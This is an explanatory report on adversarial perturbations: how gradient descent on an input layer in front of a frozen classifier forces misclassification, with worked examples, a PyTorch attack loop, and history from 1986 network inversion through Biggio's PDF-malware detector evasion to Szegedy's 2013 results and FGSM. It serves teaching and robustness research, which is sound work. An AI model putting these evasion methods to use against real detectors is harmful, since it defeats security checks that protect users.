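# Adversarial perturbations made by training an input layer in front of a fixed neural network

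## How a loss can train the input instead of the network

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning system, usually too small for a person to notice, that is computed to make the system produce a wrong output. The usual example is an image, such as the photograph of a pig in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), which a neural network labels an airliner after faint noise is added. The value added to each pixel is calculated from the network itself, although the noise looks random. Actual random noise seldom has this effect.

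One way to do that calculation is to place a small set of trainable numbers between the input and a trained network, freeze the network's weights, and train only the new numbers with the ordinary tools of deep learning. "Adjustment layer" is this report's descriptive name for those numbers. Most papers write only δ, "perturbation" or "noise". The word "layer" has a precedent, though. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) puts an "anti-adversary layer" in front of a trained classifier as a defence, which shifts each input in the direction opposite to the one an attacker would choose.

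### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and picks one of a fixed number of classes. For an image, the input x is a list of pixel values, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network processes that list in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the network's prediction is the class with the largest logit, as *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) sets out. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: with logits z₁ to z_k, the probability of class j is

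p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)).

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a given example. That number is the loss. The most common choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)) − z_y.

*Introduction to adversarial robustness*, notes on a tutorial by the computer scientists Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, works through an example with a photograph of a pig and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The loss for the correct class, "hog", is 0.0039, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.996. A probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69.

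The gradient of the loss lists one derivative for each adjustable number, which is how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Repeating this over many batches of examples lowers the average loss. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep, starting at the loss and working backward through the layers. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to turn the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output into the derivative with respect to its input, and passes that to the layer before it.

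### The fixed network and the additive layer

Backpropagation can be used to adjust a network's input instead of its weights. Mądry and Kolter explain in their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, that the loss is differentiable in both the weights and the input, so the gradient descent that finds good weights can also find an adversarial perturbation δ. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, likewise describe the attack as close to standard training, except that the weights stay constant and the input changes.

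The simplest adjustment layer adds one trainable number to each input value:

x' = x + δ.

Here x is the original input, δ has the same shape as x, and the fixed network receives x'. Training usually starts with every entry of δ at zero, so the first forward pass reproduces the network's ordinary output. The entries can all start at zero because each one feeds into a different column of already trained weights. A network's hidden weights could not all start at zero, because units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical.

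The chain rule gives the gradient on δ. Changing δ_i changes x'_i by the same amount and leaves every other entry of x' alone, so the derivative of x'_k with respect to δ_i is 1 when k = i and 0 otherwise. Therefore

∂L/∂δ_i = Σ_k (∂L/∂x'_k)(∂x'_k/∂δ_i) = ∂L/∂x'_i.

The gradient on the adjustment layer is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each value that enters the network. At the first step δ is zero, so x' equals x and the gradient is taken at the original input. Each later step needs a new gradient at the altered input, because the network is nonlinear and its slope changes with the input.

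Ordinary training comes within one multiplication of this quantity and then stops. Suppose the first layer computes h = Wx' + b, and backpropagation has delivered e, the derivative of the loss with respect to h. To train W, the software multiplies e by the input values, since the derivative for the weight W_ji is e_j x'_i. To get the input gradient, it multiplies e by the weights instead:

∂L/∂x'_i = Σ_j W_ji e_j.

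*Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) also notes that standard training does not use the gradient at the input layer, although one more backward step from the first hidden layer would supply it. Updating δ once therefore takes about as much computation as one training step on one example.

Because the two gradients are equal, training δ is mathematically equivalent to editing the image directly. Computer Vision News' *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning* (2018) describes the second method, which updates the image instead of the weights. Athalye does the same in a worked notebook, declaring the image a trainable variable in front of Inception v3, another pre-trained image classifier. Keeping δ separate still has practical advantages, because its size is available at every step and a programmer can penalize or limit it without changing the original image.

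Everything after δ is added counts as part of the fixed network. Image classifiers typically expect pixel values normalized to roughly zero mean and unit variance. *Introduction to adversarial robustness* adds δ before this normalization, so δ stays in the units of the original image. Backpropagation passes through the normalization as it does through any other layer.

Training the input this way requires white-box access, meaning that whoever computes the perturbation knows the network's weights and can run backpropagation through them. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples* that someone who knows the architecture and the weights can perform gradient descent on the perturbation.

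### Choosing the loss and its sign

An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce one chosen wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The two use different losses with opposite signs, which often leads to mistakes in code.

For a targeted attack, put the target class t in the place of the correct label and descend:

δ ← δ − η ∇_δ L(x + δ, t).

Here η is the learning rate. This is training in the ordinary sense, with a false label. For an untargeted attack, keep the true class y and ascend:

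δ ← δ + η ∇_δ L(x + δ, y).

Standard optimisers only minimise, so code for the untargeted case usually minimises the negative of the loss. Guerzhoy and Zhang minimise the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which is equivalent because this logarithm is the negative of the cross-entropy loss.

The two losses also differ in the size of the gradient that enters the backward pass at the start. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class j is p_j, minus 1 if j is the class named in the loss. For the pig photograph, "hog" has probability 0.996, so in the untargeted loss the derivative on the hog logit is 0.996 − 1, or about −0.004, and the derivatives on all the other logits add up to only 0.004. In a targeted loss for a class with a probability near zero, the derivative on that class's logit is close to −1, which is about 250 times as large in magnitude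 as the hog derivative in the untargeted loss.

The untargeted run in *Introduction to adversarial robustness* fits this. Each pixel value could move by at most 2/255 of its full range, and the run took 30 steps of plain gradient descent on the negated loss, starting from δ = 0. The loss for "hog" rose from 0.0039 to 0.0069 after 5 steps, 0.016 after 10 and 0.080 after 15, when the network still gave the right answer with a probability of 92%. By step 20 the loss was 11.9. At the end the network labelled the picture a wombat with a probability above 99.99%, and the probability of "hog" was about one in a million. One photograph proves little about how often this works, but it shows how such a run progresses. The loss rises slowly while the correct class has nearly all the probability, then rapidly as that probability collapses. Methods that step along the sign of the gradient avoid the slow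 start because they discard the gradient's size.

Katzir and Elovici studied this difference in defensive distillation, a way of training a classifier that widens the gap between its top logit and the rest until the gradient of the true-class loss is often too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Untargeted attacks on the true-class loss then have no gradient to follow, but targeted attacks still work because the gradient toward a wrong label remains large. They concluded that no one can block targeted attacks without also destroying the network's ability to learn, since both depend on the same signal. The difference between the two attacks follows from the derivative above, but the conclusion is less secure because a network in service does not need to go on learning. Its owner could in principle give up a usable gradient after training, though that might not stop an attacker.

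For both kinds of attack, success depends on a comparison of logits. The margin is the target's logit minus the logit of the competing output, and the target wins when the margin is positive. With many classes the competitor that matters is the strongest one, and Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, accordingly writes the condition for a targeted attack as a comparison between the target's score and the largest of the others. With only two classes the cross-entropy loss for the target depends on the margin m and nothing else:

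L = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The target's probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the formula of logistic regression, as in the lecture notes of Jamieson (2018).

### Multiplying instead of adding

An adjustment layer can take other forms. Chan defines an adversarial attack in general as any mapping from inputs to inputs that leads to the target class, with addition as a special case, and *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) names multiplicative noise, a filter and a whole neural network as possible mappings. Multiplication is the closest relative of addition and a useful contrast. Give each input value its own trainable factor:

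x' = a ⊙ x, that is, x'_i = a_i x_i.

Every factor starts at 1, which leaves the input unchanged. The derivative of x'_i with respect to a_i is x_i, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a_i = x_i · ∂L/∂x'_i.

The gradient on the factor is the input gradient times the input value x_i. Where x_i is zero, the gradient on the factor is also zero, so training never changes the factor. Any factor times zero is still zero, so a multiplicative layer cannot change an input value of zero. In an image of a white digit on a black background, where black is 0, such a layer can dim or brighten the strokes but cannot change the background, whereas an additive layer can draw new marks there.

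Small values also change more slowly. One step at learning rate η changes the factor by −η x_i times the input gradient, so x'_i changes by −η x_i² times the input gradient. A pixel at 0.1 therefore moves a hundredth as far as a pixel at 1 with the same input gradient.

Addition can make any change that multiplication can, by setting δ_i = (a_i − 1)x_i. For a single input, the additive layer can already reach every possible x', so a richer layer, such as a full matrix of weights, adds no new outcomes. The other forms are useful when the limits on the change differ. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) describes "elementwise scaling", which multiplies each coordinate by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This limit is proportional to the coordinate's value, so a bright pixel can change more than a dark one.

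### How large δ may be

Without a limit on δ, the task is trivial, because a large enough δ can replace a picture of a pig with a picture of an airliner. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size of δ allowed, as measured by a norm, which turns a list of changes into one number. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists the four norms in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so with a budget of ε in ℓ∞, every pixel can change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of values that changed. Katzir and Elovici call such measures a proxy for human perception, and two perturbations of equal norm can differ greatly in how visible they are. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*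 (2022), additive perturbations limited by one of these norms are the most widely studied way of measuring a network's robustness, and researchers either fix ε and look for the most damaging δ within it or look for the smallest δ that changes the decision. If a gradient step takes δ beyond a fixed budget, projection replaces it with the nearest δ within the budget.

### A network with four inputs

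The whole procedure fits on a few lines if the fixed network is small enough. Take an input of four values, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5), and a two-class network whose margin for the target class is m = w·x, with fixed weights w = (2, −1, −3, 1). At the start

m = 1.2 − 0.3 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −1.

The target loses, with a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The targeted loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ 1.31.

Now put δ = (0, 0, 0, 0) in front of the network, so that m = w·(x + δ). The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is minus the probability that the target still lacks, or −0.731. The derivative of m with respect to δ is w. The chain rule multiplies the two:

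∇_δ L = −0.731w = (−1.462, 0.731, 2.193, −0.731).

One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of this from zero:

δ = (0.146, −0.073, −0.219, 0.073).

The altered input is (0.746, 0.227, 0.581, 0.573). Its margin is 0.10 and the target's probability is 0.52, so the prediction has flipped. Training raised the inputs with positive weights and lowered those with negative weights. The third input, which has the largest weight, changed most. The norms of this δ are 0.219 (ℓ∞), 0.283 (ℓ2), 0.512 (ℓ1) and 4 (ℓ0).

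The second step is smaller because the gradient is proportional to the probability the target still lacks, which is now only 0.476. This step brings the margin to 0.81 and the target's probability to 0.69. Further steps raise the probability by smaller and smaller amounts, but the loss never quite reaches zero, so δ would keep growing for as long as the loop ran.

One step from the same starting point could train the added δ, the multiplying factors a, or the network's weights w (which ordinary training would change), so the three can be compared directly.

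| Trained by the step | Gradient | Value after one step | Margin | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ, starting at 0 | (−1.462, 0.731, 2.193, −0.731) | (0.146, −0.073, −0.219, 0.073) | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| a, starting at 1 | (−0.877, 0.219, 1.755, −0.366) | (1.088, 0.978, 0.825, 1.037) | −0.45 | 0.39 |
| w, starting at (2, −1, −3, 1) | (−0.439, −0.219, −0.585, −0.366) | (2.044, −0.978, −2.942, 1.037) | −0.90 | 0.29 |

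All three steps lower the same loss at the same learning rate. The step on δ raises the margin by 0.0731 times the sum of the squared weights (15), while the step on w raises it by 0.0731 times the sum of the squared inputs (1.34). Training the input raises the margin more in this example because the weights are large compared with the input values. The step on the multiplicative layer raises the margin by an amount between these two, and less than the step on δ because all the inputs are below 1.

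In this example, the margin is a linear function of the input, so the gradient predicts exactly how a step of any length changes the margin. In a deep network, the prediction is accurate only near the input where backpropagation computed the gradient.

### The loop in code

University of Toronto's *Adversarial Examples*, a set of teaching notes, applies the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The notes first train a small fully connected network in the usual way. They then take an image of a 5 and train a perturbation that makes the network classify it as a 3. Slightly shortened, the second part runs:

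```python
noise = torch.randn(1, 28, 28) * 0.01       # the adjustment layer
noise.requires_grad = True                  # ask for its gradient

# the optimiser receives the noise and nothing else
optimizer = optim.Adam([noise], lr=0.01, weight_decay=1)

for i in range(1000):
    adv_image = torch.clamp(image + noise, 0, 1)   # keep pixels valid
    loss = criterion(model(adv_image), target)     # target: the digit 3
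    loss.backward()                                # backpropagation
    optimizer.step()                               # changes only the noise
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The line of code that creates the optimiser determines whether training changes the network or the input. When the notes train the network, they give the optimiser the network's 40,480 weights. Here they give it the 784 values of the noise instead. The optimiser is Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each number to the recent history of its gradients. It changes only the values it is given, so the network stays fixed even though the backward pass also computes gradients for its weights. Those gradients accumulate in memory but are never used.

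The Toronto notes start the noise at small random values, whereas many other implementations start it at zero. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter on defences, gives code that creates a tensor of zeros called delta in the shape of the input, runs the backward pass and reads the input gradient from delta. The difference is small, because the noise in the Toronto notes has a starting spread of only 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A later function in the same notes drops the factor of 0.01, so the initial noise overwhelms the image until the optimiser shrinks it.

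Weight decay, which is commonly used to keep a network's weights small, here keeps the perturbation δ small. At every step it adds a multiple of each trainable number to that number's gradient, which pulls the number toward zero. At a strength of 1, this is equivalent to minimising the loss plus half the squared ℓ2 norm of δ. In the four-input example, the minimum of this sum is at δ = (0.343, −0.172, −0.515, 0.172), where the pull toward zero cancels the pull of the loss. The target's probability there is 0.83. Without weight decay, the probability would approach 1 as δ grew without bound.

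Weight decay penalises large noise but sets no limit on its size, so the final size depends on how much the noise can improve the network's loss. Chan distinguishes this kind of attack, which adds the size of the change to the objective, from one that maximises the attack objective within a fixed size limit and one that minimises the size subject to success. He adds that all three reach the same optimum under suitable settings. That is reasonable for the linear classifiers he analyses, but a deep network's loss has many local optima, so the three searches may end at different ones. Guerzhoy and Zhang handle size more crudely, by running the descent and then rescaling the result until it is imperceptible.

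The clamp in the loop sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and no gradient passes through the pixels it changes. MNIST backgrounds are exactly 0, so the loss has no influence on background pixels where the random start put negative noise. Only the weight decay acts on that noise until it has brought it back up to zero.

The notes demonstrate the attack on a handful of digits and report no success rate. They say that the altered 5 still looks like a 5 to a person while the network misclassifies it, and that the same steps work for other images and architectures. The example for other architectures is supposed to use a convolutional network, but the line that should build one builds another fully connected network. A different version of the University of Toronto notes does train a convolutional network and attacks it with the same loop, changing only the model passed in.

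## From computing an input to finding a nearby one, 1986 to 2013

Researchers had been training the inputs of fixed networks for 27 years before anyone used the technique to make an image classifier misclassify a photograph that looks unchanged. The early work used the same input gradient and nearly the same loop as the University of Toronto notes, but mostly to find which inputs lead to a given output. In 2013, two groups instead looked for an input that is close to an existing one but produces a wrong output.

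### Running a network backward

Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, propagated a network's error back to its input units and adjusted their activations, instead of the weights, until the network produced a specified output. He tested this on a much simplified relative of NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg's text-to-speech network, running it in reverse to go from sounds to spelling. In one variant, the sounds arrived one at a time, and each new sound required refining the previous estimate of the spelling.

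Three years later Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for any continuous multilayer network. *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999) credits Williams with the first version and says that Linden and Kindermann found the method independently. Linden (1992), in a Usenet post, also named Williams's paper as the earliest he had found. The idea may be slightly older, because Rossen's *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* lists a 1985 textbook on signal processing among the earlier iterative methods.

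Mache (1995), in *The Algorithm*, a page from the manual of a neural-network simulator, describes a loop like the one in the Toronto notes, except that it trains the input itself instead of an added δ. The simulator starts from the same value in every input unit, lowers the squared error between the output and a target, and stops when the two are close enough. With target values t_k and outputs f_k(x), the loss and the update are

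E(x) = Σ_k (t_k − f_k(x))²,  x ← x − η ∂E/∂x.

Linden and Kindermann noted that different starting points can lead to different answers. A network usually has far more inputs than outputs, so many different inputs give the same output. For example, suppose the target output for the four-input network with weights (2, −1, −3, 1) is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of zero. Descent reaches two correct answers from two starting points. It ends at (0.733, 0.233, 0.600, 0.567) when it starts from (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5), and at (0.567, 0.467, 0.400, 0.533) when it starts from 0.5 in every position. The gradient of this network always points along the weights, so each search ends at the solution closest to its starting point.

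There is no such guarantee for a deep network, but a search that starts at a photograph still has a good chance of ending near it. Lu and colleagues counted this sensitivity to the starting point as a disadvantage because they wanted a systematic picture of all the inputs that lead to an output, but it helps someone who wants to alter a particular photograph.

### What the early researchers wanted from inversion

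Most of this work aimed to examine networks or put them to use. Linden and Kindermann proposed inversion for detecting the features that a network responds to, solving constraint problems and testing reliability. Rossen intended his method for process control and for explaining how a network operates. He replaced the iterative search with a formula that undoes the layers one at a time, and the same calculation gives directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. These changes can be large, unlike adversarial perturbations, which are small and do affect the output.

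Inversion also exposed errors that had not shown up on ordinary test images. Lu and colleagues trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from postal codes, and it classified about 80% of the remaining digits correctly. They then used linear programming instead of gradient descent to compute 300 inputs that gave the same outputs as real digits. People could not read any of these images as a digit, but the network classified them all as digits. The 2013 examples show the opposite error, in which people can recognize the image but the network misclassifies it.

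Some of the early work did ask the input to stay near a given one. Lu and colleagues report that Linden and Kindermann also tried a loss with a penalty on the distance from a chosen input x*. In the squared form that is usual for such penalties, it reads

E(x) = Σ_k (t_k − f_k(x))² + λ Σ_i (x_i − x*_i)².

Lu and colleagues objected that minimising this loss cannot produce the exact output requested unless x* already produces it. At the minimum, the slopes of the two terms must cancel. The penalty has a nonzero slope everywhere except at x*, so at a minimum anywhere else the first term must also have a nonzero slope, which means the output still misses its target. When they tried the method on a network with six inputs, it failed to converge in 10,000 steps, even with a small λ. Their own method required the output to match exactly and minimised the distance to a reference point, which is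 close to the problem that researchers posed for image classifiers in 2013. They used it to trace the boundary between two classes in a problem with two inputs, starting from random reference points.

The objection does not apply when the goal is a wrong label, because the classifier only has to rank the target class first. Its output does not need to match an exact value, so a compromise between the two terms is good enough.

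Linden recalled in his 1992 post that the 1989 paper had pointed out that inversion easily generates counterexamples very close to the class boundaries. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundary. This anticipates adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs perturbed to fool it. The post gives no figure for how close the counterexamples were to ordinary images.

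### Evading a detector within a maximum distance

Computer-security researchers arrived at the same technique from a practical problem. Someone who wants to get a malicious file past a detector can alter it only so far before it stops working. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, treated this as gradient descent under a limit. The detector computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and solves

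minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance suited to the application. In terms of the adjustment layer, δ is x − x⁰ and d_max is the perturbation budget.

At each iteration, their algorithm rescales the gradient to length one and moves x a fixed distance against it. If x is then more than d_max from x⁰, the algorithm projects it back onto the boundary of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent, which became the standard attack in 2017, has the same structure. Their search continues after the sample has crossed the decision boundary, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a sample that had only just crossed.

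Gradient descent on the score alone can get stuck. Training constrains g only where there are training samples, and elsewhere the score may be flat or even rise again. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples x_1 to x_n:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The function k is largest when x equals x_i and decreases with distance, and the width h controls how quickly. The sum therefore estimates how densely legitimate samples surround x. Its gradient pulls x toward the nearest of them, with a strength set by λ. When λ is zero, the problem reduces to the first one.

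They illustrated the effect on MNIST digits with a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images to tell 3 from 7. This kind of classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest samples on both sides. The changes to an image were not meant to be invisible and could total up to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the altered 3 looked only faintly like a 7, but the machine still classified it as a 7. With the term, the image became a recognisable mixture of the two digits.

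The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Adding content to a PDF is easy, but removing it tends to break the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, and measured how many malicious files it missed as the limit on added keywords rose from 0 to 50. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear support vector machine. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

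Neural networks were much harder to evade, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to flat regions in the networks' scores. The score was g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is the logit, so the chain rule multiplies every derivative of h by g(1 − g). For a file with a score of 0.999, this factor is about 0.001. Rescaling the gradient restores the length of the step, but the algorithm also stops when a step barely changes the score, which can happen immediately in a flat region. The density term gave the search a direction to follow and made evasion much more successful. Minimising −log(1 − g), the cross-entropy loss for the legitimate class, would have been another remedy, because it keeps the gradient large for a file with a high score, as the targeted loss does for the pig photograph. The networks may therefore have been hard to evade more because of the choice of loss than because they were robust.

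The experiment also tested attackers who could not see the detector's weights. They trained a substitute on 100 files labeled by the real detector and computed the changes against the substitute. Without the density term, these changes worked on the real detector almost as often as changes computed with full knowledge of it. This is an early case of transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also works on another.

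### The closest image with a wrong label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the search to deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the results. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r, which plays the part of δ:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

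Here f(x + r) is the label that the network assigns, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each of them between 0 and 1. Whether the label is l is a yes-or-no matter and has no gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with the network's ordinary loss for the label l:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The number c sets the price of a larger change. The procedure runs as follows:

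1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and choose a wrong label l.
2. Fix a value of c.
3. Train r to lower c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with the weights frozen and the pixels kept within their limits.
4. Check whether the network now assigns the label l.
5. Try other values of c and keep the smallest r that succeeded.

For step 3 they used L-BFGS, and the procedure became known as the L-BFGS attack. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, so it takes small steps of a preset size. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which indicates how far the slope will hold and so how far to step. The curvature of a loss in n variables is a table of n² numbers, or about 615,000 for an MNIST digit and over 22 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates that table from how the gradient changes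 between steps. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, keeps only the last few steps and gradient changes and works out the next direction from those. The box-constrained version also keeps every variable within fixed limits. All of these methods start from the same input gradient and differ in how they turn it into a step.

The four-input network illustrates the search over c. Its margin starts at −1, and the size of r here is its Euclidean length. For each c, the best r points along the weights, and its length is such that increasing it slightly would raise the size penalty as much as it lowers the loss.

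| c | Length of r | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | −1.00 | original |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | −0.60 | original |
| 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | target |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.05 | target |

The shortest change that reaches the boundary has a length of 0.258, and the search approaches it as c falls to 1.94. At higher values of c, the penalty keeps r too short to change the label, and at lower values r is longer than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues say they search for the smallest c that succeeds, but because c multiplies the size of r, the largest successful c gives the closest image. Their wording would be right if c multiplied the loss instead, as it does in some later penalty methods.

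The procedure would find the smallest adversarial change if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest region. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search may have missed a smaller change. The reported distances are therefore upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On MNIST, they altered the training images for each of six models until the model misclassified all of them. The average distortion was 0.058, or about 15 grey levels out of 255, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units that misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test images. It was 0.065 for a similar network with 200 units in each hidden layer.

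Three of the six models were linear classifiers with no hidden layers, which differed only in the strength of their weight decay. The one with the weakest decay needed a distortion of 0.062, about as much as the deeper networks, so depth did not explain the models' vulnerability. Stronger decay raised the distortion to 0.10 and then 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

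The best-known pictures came from AlexNet, a deep network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues altered correctly classified photographs until AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels if they measured it as they did for the digits. They say they chose the examples strictly at random. They also took a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on images from YouTube, and put a car detector on top of its features. Small changes to photographs of cars made the detector miss the cars. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a visually similar image that the network mislabelled, which is a stronger result than a few striking pictures. The figures for the digits are averages over many images, but the evidence on transfer comes only from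 small networks.

### Testing the changes on other networks

In the first transfer test, Szegedy and colleagues computed altered training images for each of the same six MNIST models and tested the other five on them. Images computed for the 200-unit network, for instance, raised the error of the 100-unit network from 0% to 20.3%, while images computed for the 100-unit network gave the 200-unit network an error of 6.6%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either set of changes, caused no errors in these two networks.

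Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images computed for the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. Images computed for this classifier fooled both of the deeper networks nearly half the time, but they were more than twice as distorted as the images computed for the deeper networks themselves.

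In the second test, Szegedy and colleagues checked whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different numbers of hidden units. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. For each network, the researchers then computed the smallest adversarial changes they could find for the test images and tried them on the other two networks. They repeated the trial with the same changes scaled up to a distortion of 0.1.

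| Computed for | Tested on | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest changes transferred weakly between networks trained on different data, causing error rates of 5 to 8% against a base rate of about 2%. Larger changes caused error rates of 22 to 50%, although random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Larger changes probably transfer better because the smallest change moves an image only just across the boundary of the network it was computed for. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so the image has to move further in the same direction to cross both. Biggio and colleagues' attack does move it further, because it keeps lowering the score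 after the image crosses the first boundary.

### Why the result was surprising

Researchers had generally assumed that a network that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify every image very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues call this an implicit assumption of smoothness, and tests with random noise appear to support it. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Computed changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

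If nearly every image has a misclassified neighbour, it seems odd that the network misclassifies so few test images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form "pockets" that are very improbable but lie close to almost every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. They said that they did not know how often such examples occur.

Transfer was the most unexpected finding, because training starts from random weights and one would expect a network's exact flaws to vary by chance from one run to the next. If networks with different designs and training images share some flaws, those flaws must come partly from what the networks have in common, such as the task, the type of data and the training method. The paper does not establish which of these matters.

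Szegedy and colleagues proposed limiting the problem by adding a training penalty on an upper bound for how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For AlexNet's eight layers, leaving aside the normalisation layers, they calculated bounds from 2.75 to 11, whose product is nearly 800,000. A small change at the input could therefore become a large one at the output. They stressed that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds would rule them out.

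They also mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, continually replacing them as the network learned. This cut its test error on normal images to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under weight decay alone. It helped only when they also computed changes to the outputs of the hidden layers. They did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

### Who was first

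The two groups published within months of each other, and neither paper cites the other, Williams, or Linden and Kindermann. Biggio and colleagues traced their gradient method to Golland's 2002 work on kernel classifiers.

Machine-learning researchers usually date the subject from a paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow (2018), a co-author, wrote in notes to a talk that the paper first drew the deep-learning community's attention to such mistakes. The International Conference on Learning Representations made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

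In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how to fool spam filters, and call the 2014 date assumed in many papers a misconception. Dalvi's work and that of Lowd and Meek soon after showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio and Roli also maintain that researchers had shown transfer between learning algorithms before anyone showed it for deep networks. Both co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, so they have a stake in the question, but the dates support their claim for attacks against classifiers in general.

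The competing claims mostly concern different achievements. Williams has the strongest claim to being first to train the input of a fixed network by backpropagation, and the security researchers were first to treat a limited change to an input as an attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers fail under changes too small to notice, and that some of these changes also cause errors in networks trained on entirely separate images.

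## One signed gradient step and its repetition, 2014 to 2016

The L-BFGS attack trains a perturbation over many steps and repeats the training for several values of c. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced this to one step that needs a single backward pass, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label, whereas FGSM takes a maximum perturbation size ε as given and uses the full amount to raise the loss.

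### The best step within a budget

Write g for the input gradient of the loss on the correct class y. For a small δ, the loss is nearly a linear function of the changes:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i.

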